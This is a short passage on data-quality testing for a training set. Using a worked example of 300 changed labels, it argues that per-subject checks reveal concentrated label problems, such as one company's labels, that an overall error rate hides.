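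These tests should cover each subject separately. If removing a cluster changes 300 labels in a set of a million, the overall rate is only 0.03%. But if all 300 concern one company with only 400 labels, the change affects 75% of that company's labels, and the developer should leave all 400 out of training.
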